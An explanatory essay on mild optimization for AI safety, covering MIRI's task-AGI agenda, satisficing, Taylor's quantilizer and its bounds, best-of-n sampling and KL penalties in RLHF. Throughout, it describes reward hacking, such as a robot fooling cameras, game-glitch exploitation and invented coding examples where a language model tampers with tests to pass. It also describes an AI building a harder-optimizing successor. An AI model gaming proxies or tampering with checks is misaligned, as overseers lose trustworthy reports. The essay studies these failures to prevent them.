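# Mild optimization and the rise of reinforcement learning for reasoning models

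## What was mild optimization, and why was it asked of a task-directed AGI?

Mild optimization is the idea that an AI system should pursue a goal well enough and then stop, rather than seek the highest attainable score. It took shape in the mid-2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He and his colleagues had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. The idea has become topical again since 2024 because AI companies now train language models on a large scale to reach results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests, and this training selects strongly for a high score.

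In the standard example, from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky asks for a system that, when told to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops. He fears a system that goes on to fill galaxies with pink cars because every further step still improves its score by a tiny amount. The idea is also called "soft optimization" or "good-not-great optimization".

### Tasks and sovereigns

The car painter is a task-directed AGI, or task AGI, meaning a general AI that carries out limited orders from its users, each achievable with bounded effort. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a machine a genie. He contrasted it with a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals for the world. People using a genie do the long-range planning themselves and give it one task at a time.

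Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists several reasons why the genie might be safer than a sovereign. It can check with its users before and during the work, provided it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its makers can limit its powers because a limited task needs only limited means, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The task is also bounded in space and time. Finally, the makers have less to specify. Describing "cure cancer" so that no patient dies of the cure is hard, but probably easier than describing everything that people value. Still, the claimed improvement is only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and there is a new hazard, because the owners of a machine that takes orders face temptation for as long as they use it.

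Most of the difficulty is in getting a task-directed AGI to do just the task it was given. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of an AGI told to just paint all the cars on Earth pink, and describes ways this could go wrong. The AGI might paint everything that could conceivably count as a car. It might use white paint under pink light, because white is cheaper, or build a second AI that paints the cars and then keeps going. Nobody can list every such failure, so forbidding them one by one won't work. Arbital's *Limited AGI* recommends not running the dangerous search at all, rather than running it and trying to make sure it returns the right answer. It classes mild optimization as a very general limit of this kind.

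Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favoured systems that act on predictions of what their users would approve, doubted that the genie added much safety. In the comments under the task AGI page, he imagined a genie that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts the person's answer. It would fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have done so or if it predicted wrongly, and he expected most wrong predictions about people to cause ordinary, regrettable mistakes. He also argued that a genie that needs a human for every larger decision would work at a severe disadvantage. Yudkowsky replied that other optimization pressures in the system could select the one proposal that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build safely than a cautious genie. They did not resolve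 their disagreement, which was about whether a strong search tends to find the errors in whatever standard it has to meet. The case for mild optimization also depends on whether it does.

### Scores that stand in for goals

A machine optimizes something measurable, which is rarely exactly what people want. The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is what the system actually optimizes. Christiano passed on an example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose group had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot (he thought it was a block) and then to bring that about. The robot held the block far from the slot, but positioned so that it looked slotted to the cameras. This satisfied the proxy reward, which depended on how the block looked, but not the true reward, which was to have the block in the slot. As Christiano remembered it, the group fixed the problem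 by adding data on the position of the robot's joints.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a ministry funds schools by their exam results, schools drill pupils for the exam, and the results become a worse measure of what pupils know.

How much damage this does depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high proxy reward. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) mention in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that makers of chess games often restrict how many moves ahead the program searches, so that a human opponent has a chance. Search depth, counted in moves, measures the optimization pressure in this case.

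Reward hacking is getting high proxy reward in a way that does not do the intended task. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that learns a video game from the score alone. Once it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it exploits the glitch and ignores the game that the programmers cared about. A more capable learner is better at finding glitches, so an increase in capability can make the program less likely to win in the intended sense. (They themselves keep the term "reward hacking" for a narrower case, in which a system takes over the mechanism that dispenses the reward. The broader sense is the one used here.)

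The game player learns by reinforcement learning, and so do today's reasoning models. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training procedure makes the actions that scored well more likely. The system's policy, usually written $\pi$, gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Plain reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, $E_\pi[R]$, so it always favours a higher expected reward, however high the reward already is. A reference policy is the policy that optimization starts from, such as a language model that has so far only learned to imitate text. It serves as a baseline for measuring change. If the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a thousand attempts and the trained policy gives it half the time, training has made that answer 500 times as likely.

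### Why low impact and satisficing are not enough

An obvious remedy is to penalize side effects. A system designed this way, called low-impact, loses points for every change it makes to the world beyond the task. But a maximizer will work as hard to reduce the penalty as it does to complete the task. Yudkowsky expected a low-impact maximizer to reduce its impact down to the twentieth decimal place and, in doing so, to exploit even a subtle flaw in the way impact was measured. Taylor and colleagues give an example. Suppose a machine builds someone a house, and the measure counts every later change in the owner's life as impact. The machine can then improve its score by building the house and keeping the owner out of it.

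Mild optimization limits the resources a system puts into a decision, whereas low impact limits the change it decides to cause. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post that launched the agenda of Taylor and colleagues, drew the same distinction. Yudkowsky wanted both. A mild system is less likely to exploit the flaws in an impact measure, and an impact measure may catch a plan that takes little effort to find but would have enormous effects.

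The other candidate is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. One version caps the utility function, the number the system tries to make large. Let $U = 1$ if at least one car is pink and $U = 0$ otherwise, so that a second pink car earns nothing. It looks as if the machine should now stop after one. In an uncertain world, though, it maximizes *expected* utility, and here

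$$E[U] = P(\text{at least one car is pink}).$$

A maximizer therefore chooses a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 over one that succeeds with probability 0.999, even though the difference is only 0.0009. Suppose that each painted car has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of not counting, perhaps because the paint failed or a sensor was faulty. The chance that at least one of $n$ cars counts is $1 - 10^{-3n}$, which is 0.999 for one car, 0.999999 for two, and never exactly 1. So although the cap limits the utility of an outcome, the system always has a reason to paint another car to make success more certain.

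Yudkowsky's general condition is that a system will use up all the energy there is if it can always improve its prospects by using one more erg (a very small unit of energy). Taylor and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a machine told to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every resource to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors are working. The argument assumes that the utility function does not penalize effort. A penalty would change the result, but effort would then be another quantity that somebody has to measure without leaving loopholes.

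A less naive version sets the threshold on expected utility itself. The system may carry out any plan with, say, $E[U] \geq 0.95$. This allows a mild plan but also an extreme one, since a plan with a success probability of 0.99999999 also meets the threshold. Bostrom had suggested satisficing and acknowledged this flaw, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement. Whether a satisficer behaves mildly therefore depends on the order in which it finds plans.

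The problem gets worse if the system can rewrite itself, because becoming a maximizer is also a plan that very probably meets the threshold. Yudkowsky describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of its present way of choosing but also approves of others. The problem can also arise without a full rewrite. At many points in ordinary planning, taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one, and the threshold doesn't rule it out.

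### What Yudkowsky wanted from a solution

He asked for a mild way of choosing that works for bounded agents, meaning systems with too little computing power to weigh every possible plan. It should also be reflectively stable and have an adjustable setting for mildness that stays where the designers put it.

Stability is the hard subproblem, and Yudkowsky considered it the key one. Suppose the designers measure only the effort the system itself puts in. A capable enough AI could then build a second AGI that optimizes hard, just as a clever person who dislikes work may eventually build a machine to do the job because that is easier. Building the second AGI might take the first one little effort, so the plan would count as mild. Yudkowsky wanted the measure to include the optimizing done by any further optimizer that the system deliberately creates, whether in the world or inside itself. If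 $\theta$ is the mildness setting, a $\theta$-mild system might be allowed to build a $\theta$-mild helper, but nothing that optimizes harder.

The proposal that seemed to him to make some progress was MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It picks at random from the top fraction of the reference policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward, and it has no built-in indifference to becoming a maximizer. He had reservations about it. He expected most progress on the problem as a whole to come from mathematics about idealized agents with unlimited computing power, an awkward starting point for a method meant to work in bounded agents. His reason was that the machine learning of the day could hardly exhibit self-replacement or the building of helpers.

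### The 2016 agenda and what came of it

In May 2016, MIRI announced a research programme on what would happen if techniques like the machine learning of the time led to AGI (MIRI, 2016). Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the team, were to spend most of their time on it for at least a year, and much of the work was to be about task-directed AI. Mild optimization was the seventh of eight problems and was meant to back up the sixth, low impact. If the impact criteria missed something, a limit on effort might still contain the damage, since large effects usually come from large efforts. Researchers would first have to define effort. The limit could then be an absolute cap, or only as much effort as the system needs to succeed with reasonably high probability.

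Nobody had done so by July, when Taylor and colleagues published the agenda. They called mild optimization "a wide-open field of study". They also observed that many AI systems of 2016 were already mild, but only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder, and that this kind of mildness fades as systems improve. Machine learning had some related techniques. The agenda counts early stopping, in which engineers halt training before a model fits its training data too closely, as ad hoc mild optimization. But a penalty on "optimizing too hard" needs a measure of optimization, and as far as Taylor and colleagues knew, nobody had tried to build such a penalty.

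They suggested starting with a penalty on displays of high intelligence that would still leave the system fast and efficient, or extending the quantilizer to settings where its reference distribution is hard to specify. They also proposed a set of Atari-like games with exploitable bugs, in which researchers could look for designs that score well without exploiting the bugs. Researchers could have built these games with the tools of 2016, without first defining effort.

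Little public work on mild optimization followed. MIRI's chart comparing the new agenda with its own older one and with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda led by researchers at Google Brain, shows no counterpart to mild optimization in either, so no related research programme was likely to pick it up. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI scored its 2016 progress on error tolerance, which means keeping a system safe when its objective is slightly wrong, at 1 out of 5. It had forecast a 3, and it forecast another 1 for 2017. Error tolerance also covers other problems, so the score is only a rough guide to progress on mild optimization. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) then reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. By December, MIRI (2017) described its recent research as mostly decision theory and related foundations, although it still saw task-based AGI as the most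 likely route to a good outcome.

Some of the institute's work that year was private, so its publications may understate what its staff tried. However, an outside reviewer had the same impression from the published record. The *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) found that the turn towards machine learning was less of a change than its author had thought. MIRI moved to different, engineering-heavy projects between 2017 and 2020, and later made policy and communications its main concern.

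The idea survived elsewhere as a small research topic. Shallow Review, a 2025 survey of AI safety research, lists four papers under "mild optimisation", compared with 44 under sparse coding, a method for interpreting the inside of neural networks. It names Google DeepMind as the funder of the mild optimization work. Its one-line summary of the aim is to get AI "to satisfice rather than maximise", which Yudkowsky had argued was not enough.

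## How does a quantilizer limit optimization, and what does it guarantee?

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer draws at random from the top-ranked actions, giving ordinary ones more weight than strange ones, whereas a satisficer may carry out any plan that clears its threshold. In announcing Taylor's paper, MIRI suggested a reference policy that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

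### The definition and the main bound

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$, and $R(a)$ for the action's proxy reward. List the actions from the highest proxy reward down, and cut the list where the actions above the cut have a combined probability of $q$ under the reference policy. A $q$-quantilizer gives each action above the cut the probability

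$$Q_q(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}$$

and gives every action below the cut zero. Dividing by $q$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets whatever probability is left over.)

A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1% of the reference policy's actions, where the 1% is a share of probability, not of the number of actions. If the reference policy would produce any of a thousand bizarre plans only once in a million attempts, those plans together account for a millionth of the probability. At $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the reference policy. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over everything the reference policy might do.

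It follows from the definition that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The same factor limits harm. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Then

$$E_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

So the expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. In Taylor's example, a system is told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash, which is the hidden cost. If the reference policy is human traders' plans, and these would cause a crash one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer's plans would cause one at most one time in 10,000. The designers don't need to have thought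 of crashes, because the bound holds for every cost function that is never negative. But the bound is relative, so designers can't use it to tell how harmful the quantilizer could be unless they know how harmful the reference policy is.

The bound also partly provides the stability that Yudkowsky wanted. It applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other action, so if the reference policy would almost never build one, the quantilizer will rarely do so. However, the bound limits only the chance that the quantilizer builds a maximizer, not how hard that maximizer would then optimize.

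### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense. Suppose the designers require expected hidden cost to stay within $1/q$ times that of the reference policy, whatever the cost function is. Then no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, since all of the cost might lie on that action. A quantilizer collects the most proxy reward possible under this cap by raising the highest-ranked action to its cap, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

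Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restated the results in terms of true reward. He wrote the true reward as $R(a) + I(a)$, where $I$ is the hidden part, and assumed that the reference policy does tolerably well on it: $E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[I] \geq -k$ for some known $k$. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something, but will still mostly do it right when demonstrating the task. If $I$ is never positive, so that the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates it, the quantilizer has the guarantee

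$$E_{Q_q}[R + I] \;\geq\; E_{Q_q}[R] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Carey recaps two optimality results. The first applies to any strategy that takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. If $1/q$ is the largest factor by which the strategy multiplies any action's probability, then under some hidden reward consistent with the assumptions, it does no better than the $q$-quantilizer's guarantee. The second result is that a strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an action the reference policy never takes, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about that action and its hidden cost could be arbitrarily large.

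A seemingly similar rule fails badly. A designer might have the system choose the single action with the highest value of

$$R(a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the rule penalizes unusual actions. The trouble is that it then takes the same action every time. If the reference policy would take that action once in a million attempts, the rule has made it a million times as likely. An expected hidden cost of 0.001 under the reference policy, if it all lies on that action, becomes a cost of 1,000. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help when every individual action is rare, and this is the normal situation for long texts and computer programs, since even a sensible program is one of a vast number of sensible programs. Carey notes that in the limit of a continuous range of actions, every single action has probability zero and the possible loss is unlimited. The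 quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choice over many actions. (The KL penalty in RLHF applies to the model's whole distribution of answers and also leads to a randomized policy, so this argument doesn't count against it.)

### A coding task in numbers

An example with invented figures shows where the bound helps. Suppose a language model has to write a program, and the proxy reward is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The reference policy passes legitimately in 10% of attempts and by tampering with the tests in another 0.1%.

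Passing answers make up 10.1% of what the reference policy produces. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer therefore picks only from passing answers, and about 1% of its choices are tampering ($0.1/10.1$). Honest success rises from 10% to 99%, while tampering rises from 0.1% to 1%. If tampering scored slightly higher than honest work, perhaps because the checker also rewards speed, the quantilizer would still tamper only 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer would tamper every time.

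On a harder task, the reference policy might pass honestly in only 0.01% of attempts but tamper just as often as before. Honest and tampered passes together would then make up 0.11% of attempts, so nearly all of the top tenth would be failures. The quantilizer would still tamper 1% of the time but pass honestly only 0.1% of the time. If the designers instead kept only passing answers, tampering would account for $0.1/0.11$ of them, or about 91%.

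| Task and way of choosing | Honest pass | Tampering | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, reference policy | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| Easier task, $q = 0.1$ | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Hard task, reference policy | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.89% |
| Hard task, $q = 0.1$ | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Hard task, passing answers only | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The cap of $1/q$ applies to honest success as well as to tampering. With a pass-or-fail reward, the quantilizer can't change the ratio of honest passes to tampered ones, which is 100 to 1 on the easier task and 1 to 10 on the hard one. Only a better checker or a better reference policy could change it. A smaller $q$ produces more passes on the hard task, but most of them are still the result of tampering.

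How much this matters depends on how harmful the tampering is. If an honest pass counts as +1, a failure as 0 and tampering as $-L$, then quantilizing with $q = 0.1$ beats imitating the reference policy on the easier task as long as $L$ is below roughly 100. On the hard task, once $L$ exceeds 0.1, the reference policy does more harm than good and the quantilizer makes the expected loss 10 times as large, so using neither would be better.

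The lost performance is a common reason for rejecting quantilizers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers and satisficers restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and does not expect them to be worth the lost performance. This objection fits the hard task, where the quantilizer fails almost 99% of the time, much better than the easier task, where it passes every time. The amount of performance lost therefore depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds.

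### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model, is close to quantilizing. The model writes $n$ answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The program can keep an answer $a$ only if the model writes it at least once, which has probability at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely, so best-of-$n$ has the same worst-case multiplier and the same limit on expected hidden cost as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

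Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. Let $F(a)$ be the chance that a random answer from the reference policy scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n sampling returns $a$ with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n.$$

The difference between $F(a)$ and $F^-(a)$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. The $n$th powers of two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most $n$ times the difference between the numbers, which gives the same bound.

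Best-of-n sampling is weaker in other respects. On the easier coding task with $n = 10$, there is a 34% chance that none of the ten answers passes, so it returns an honest pass about 65% of the time, compared with 99% for the quantilizer. It tampers about 0.65% of the time. On the hard task it matches the quantilizer almost exactly, with 0.1% honest passes and 1% tampering.

The usual measure of how far selection has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

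$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each action has become. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. A quantilizer makes every action it might choose $1/q$ times as likely (leaving aside one that straddles the cut), so the divergence is $\log(1/q)$. At $q = 0.01$ this is 4.6 nats.

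For best-of-n sampling, Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 nats at $n = 100$. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact, but it can be far larger than the true divergence. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, sampling can at most make the better answer certain, however large $n$ is. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

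A 0.01-quantilizer and best-of-100 sampling have the same worst-case multiplier, 100, but different KL divergences. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. Suppose a policy raises the chance of one disastrous action from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales everything else down proportionally. The disaster is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have $q \approx 0.92$ and could not make any action more than about 1.09 times as likely.

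A larger $n$ isn't always better. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in robot-control models, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores as $n$ grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which true reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger.

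### What the guarantee assumes

Carey's guarantee needs a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. If the reference policy takes actions A and B half the time each, and A has a hidden reward of −1,000 and B of +1,000, the policy looks harmless because its average hidden reward is zero. But if A has a slightly higher proxy reward, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes A and gets a hidden reward of −1,000, because it never takes B, which had offset A's harm. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

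If the proxy can underrate actions by at most $c$, the quantilizer keeps a guarantee, reduced by $c(1-q)/q$. Coding fits this case fairly well, because when a flawed test rejects a correct program, the proxy underrates it by at most the value of one solved task. If hidden reward has no limit in either direction, Carey showed that only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee always comes from either full optimization or pure imitation.

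The guarantee also requires a reference policy that people can trust, and a language model that has already learned to tamper is a poor choice. If it tampers in 10% of attempts, then at $q = 0.1$ the bound allows tampering every time. Human behaviour is a more natural choice, but designers only have samples of it. They can't conclude from a thousand demonstrations without a disaster that disasters happen less than once in a million attempts. This uncertainty matters more when $q$ is small, because the quantilizer can make disasters up to $1/q$ times as likely.

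Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward may be wrong in some states. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the truth. They proved that if any pattern of errors is possible, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. Their example is a robot that gets full reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. From the reward alone, it can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is wrong.

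They also proved a positive result for a quantilizing agent of their own design. This agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, and stays there. (The threshold is a level of reward, unlike $q$, which is a share of probability.) Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states have wrong rewards and that high rewards are plentiful, so that at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of states reach the threshold. In the worst case every wrong state is among them and has a true reward of zero. The agent then gets at least

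$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right)$$

per step on average. The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which guarantees $(1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$. If 0.1% of states are wrong, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward. Maximizing agents can lose nearly all of it under the same conditions, because the state they seek out may be one of the wrong ones.

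### When the agent takes many steps

All of this treats the decision as a single draw. An agent that writes software takes hundreds of steps, and quantilizing each step separately limits the whole sequence much less. If the agent takes $T$ steps with the same $q$, a particular sequence of actions can become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely, which is ten billion times for ten steps at $q = 0.1$.

Taylor gives the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the reference policy is a coin flip, even a trader that fully controls every decision makes each one only twice as likely as the coin would. Yet the resulting record could be the source code of a dangerous AI, which coin flips would practically never produce.

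One remedy is to quantilize once, over whole plans, which restores the bound of $1/q$. But the reference policy must then produce good plans reasonably often. If it gets each of ten steps right half the time, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. The quantilizer then needs $q \approx 0.001$ to succeed reliably, so the multiplier is again about 1,000.

The other remedy is to assume that hidden costs add up from step to step. Then each step's cost is at most $1/q$ times what it would have been, and so is the total. This assumption excludes cases like the share trader, where the harm came from the pattern of trades and no single trade did any. The remedy also assumes that earlier choices don't change the situations the agent meets later.

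LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a forum page that indexes work on the idea, lists a more general version by Vanessa Kosoy from 2018. It covers a system that moves among a finite number of states, where each action affects which state comes next. Kosoy attached the unknown penalty to states, and assumed only that the reference policy's expected penalty is at most 1. The best policy against the worst such penalty is the one that maximizes

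$$E_\pi[R] - \eta \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\text{ref}}(s)},$$

where $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later times counting for less, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the hidden penalty gets. The multiplier now applies to time spent in a state, so the agent pays for going anywhere the reference policy rarely goes, by whatever route. Kosoy showed that a computer can find such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But it needs a complete description of the states and of how actions lead from one to another. For a software agent with access to the internet, nobody has one.

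Everitt and colleagues found a related problem. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies gives no protection if those policies all collect their reward from the same faulty state. They proposed choosing among policies that collect reward from separate sets of states, but considered this impractical because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

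LessWrong also lists a 2021 objection by the user itaibn0, who argued that a quantilizer amounts to a maximizer that is allowed to output only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. This is 6.6 bits for $q = 0.01$ and 20 bits for $q = 10^{-6}$.

The argument works in both directions. If plans are drawn at random from the reference policy and put in a fixed, numbered list, about one in $1/q$ falls in the top fraction $q$, so a number of roughly $\log_2(1/q)$ bits is enough to point to one. A maximizer limited to outputs of that length can therefore do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the reference policy favours plans with short descriptions, the best plan that fits into $b$ bits has probability at least about $2^{-b}$, and a quantilizer with $q$ a little below that will do at least as well as the maximizer. The objector concluded that quantilizers were a failure, since MIRI had already considered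 restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

But the two systems are equivalent only in how much proxy reward they get. A maximizer that may write any 20-bit message might always write the same one, and nothing limits the hidden harm of that message. If the message can only be a number on a list of plans drawn at random from the reference policy, choosing the best plan is best-of-n sampling, and the bound applies again as an average over possible lists. The safety therefore comes from drawing the plans from the reference policy. The objection does show how little selection a cautious $q$ allows. Ten bits are only enough to find a one-in-a-thousand plan, so a quantilizer can't reliably find plans that its reference policy would almost never produce.

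### Early simulations

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizing agent in a maze of 25 tiles. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four other tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the agent over 100 runs of a million steps each with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best one.

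Q-learning settled on the faulty tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward between 0.01 and 0.03, regardless of the number of good tiles. With four good tiles, the quantilizing agent got a similar observed reward and a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected, because it picks a tile at random and then stays there. A softer version of Q-learning, which usually but not always picks the best action, got a true reward of only 0.11. Choosing actions randomly doesn't help much if the agent still spends most of its time on the faulty tile.

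The results with a single good tile are harder to interpret. The agent got 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, even though all three thresholds allow the same two tiles, the good one and the faulty one. Choosing between the two with equal probability would average about 0.45. The differences presumably come from how the agent explored or estimated rewards. The maze also violates the assumption that high rewards are plentiful, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't test the theorem.

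Carey ran a more demanding test, using human demonstrations as the reference policy. In a driving task, the proxy reward was how far right the car was, and the reinforcement learning agent parked on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In a simulated hopping robot task, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced forever. Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by proxy reward and training a neural network to imitate only the highest-ranked ones, in some cases only the top 1%.

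The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks, but the results were mixed against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In the hopping task, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, while quantilizers with a larger $q$ gained little. In the driving and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task in which the guarantee applied, because trapping the ball could only lower the true reward. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, whereas his could only approximate one because it learned from a sample of the reference policy. He had only 380 pinball games, so the top 1% consisted of about four.

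## What restraint did chatbot training carry, and why did reasoning training drop it?

Chatbot developers used a restraint that resembles the quantilizer's cap, although they took it from a different field. They trained their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is the proxy reward. The training objective also charges the language model for moving away from the reference policy:

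$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ from the objective for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.2$, moving one nat further away improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.2.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without the penalty, the best policy gives a top-scoring answer every time. With it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

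$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Some rearranging turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

where the first part doesn't depend on $\pi$ and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is a prior belief about what to answer, and the reward is evidence. A large $\beta$ makes the evidence weak, so the policy changes little. They also point out that training without the penalty harms the model even if the reward is perfect, because the model ends up repeating its best answer and loses the original's variety.

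The table applies the formula to the two invented coding tasks from the discussion of quantilizers. In both tasks, the reference policy tampers in 0.1% of attempts. It passes honestly in 10% of attempts on the easier task and 0.01% on the hard one.

| Task and way of choosing | Honest pass | Tampering | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Easier task, penalty with $\beta = 0.2$ | 93% | 0.9% | 6% |
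| Easier task, penalty with $\beta = 0.434$ | 52% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Hard task, quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Hard task, penalty with $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.3% | 13% | 86% |
| Hard task, penalty with $\beta = 0.434$ | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |

At $\beta = 0.2$, a passing answer's weight is multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148, and a failing answer's weight is unchanged. After the weights are divided by $Z$, the tampering rate on the hard task rises from 0.1% to about 13%, compared with 1% for the quantilizer. On the easier task, tampering stays rare because honest passes are 100 times as common and get the same boost.

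Most of the gap between 13% and 1% comes from the setting of $\beta$, the penalty's weight. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalized policy can make no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, so it has a worst-case multiplier, as a quantilizer does. At $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is the same as for a quantilizer with $q \approx 0.007$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.434 lowers it to 10, and the penalized policy and the quantilizer then give the same result on the hard task. On the easier task, the penalized policy passes honestly only 52% of the time, against 99% for the quantilizer. This agrees with Taylor's proof that no rule with the same worst-case multiplier collects more proxy reward than a quantilizer.

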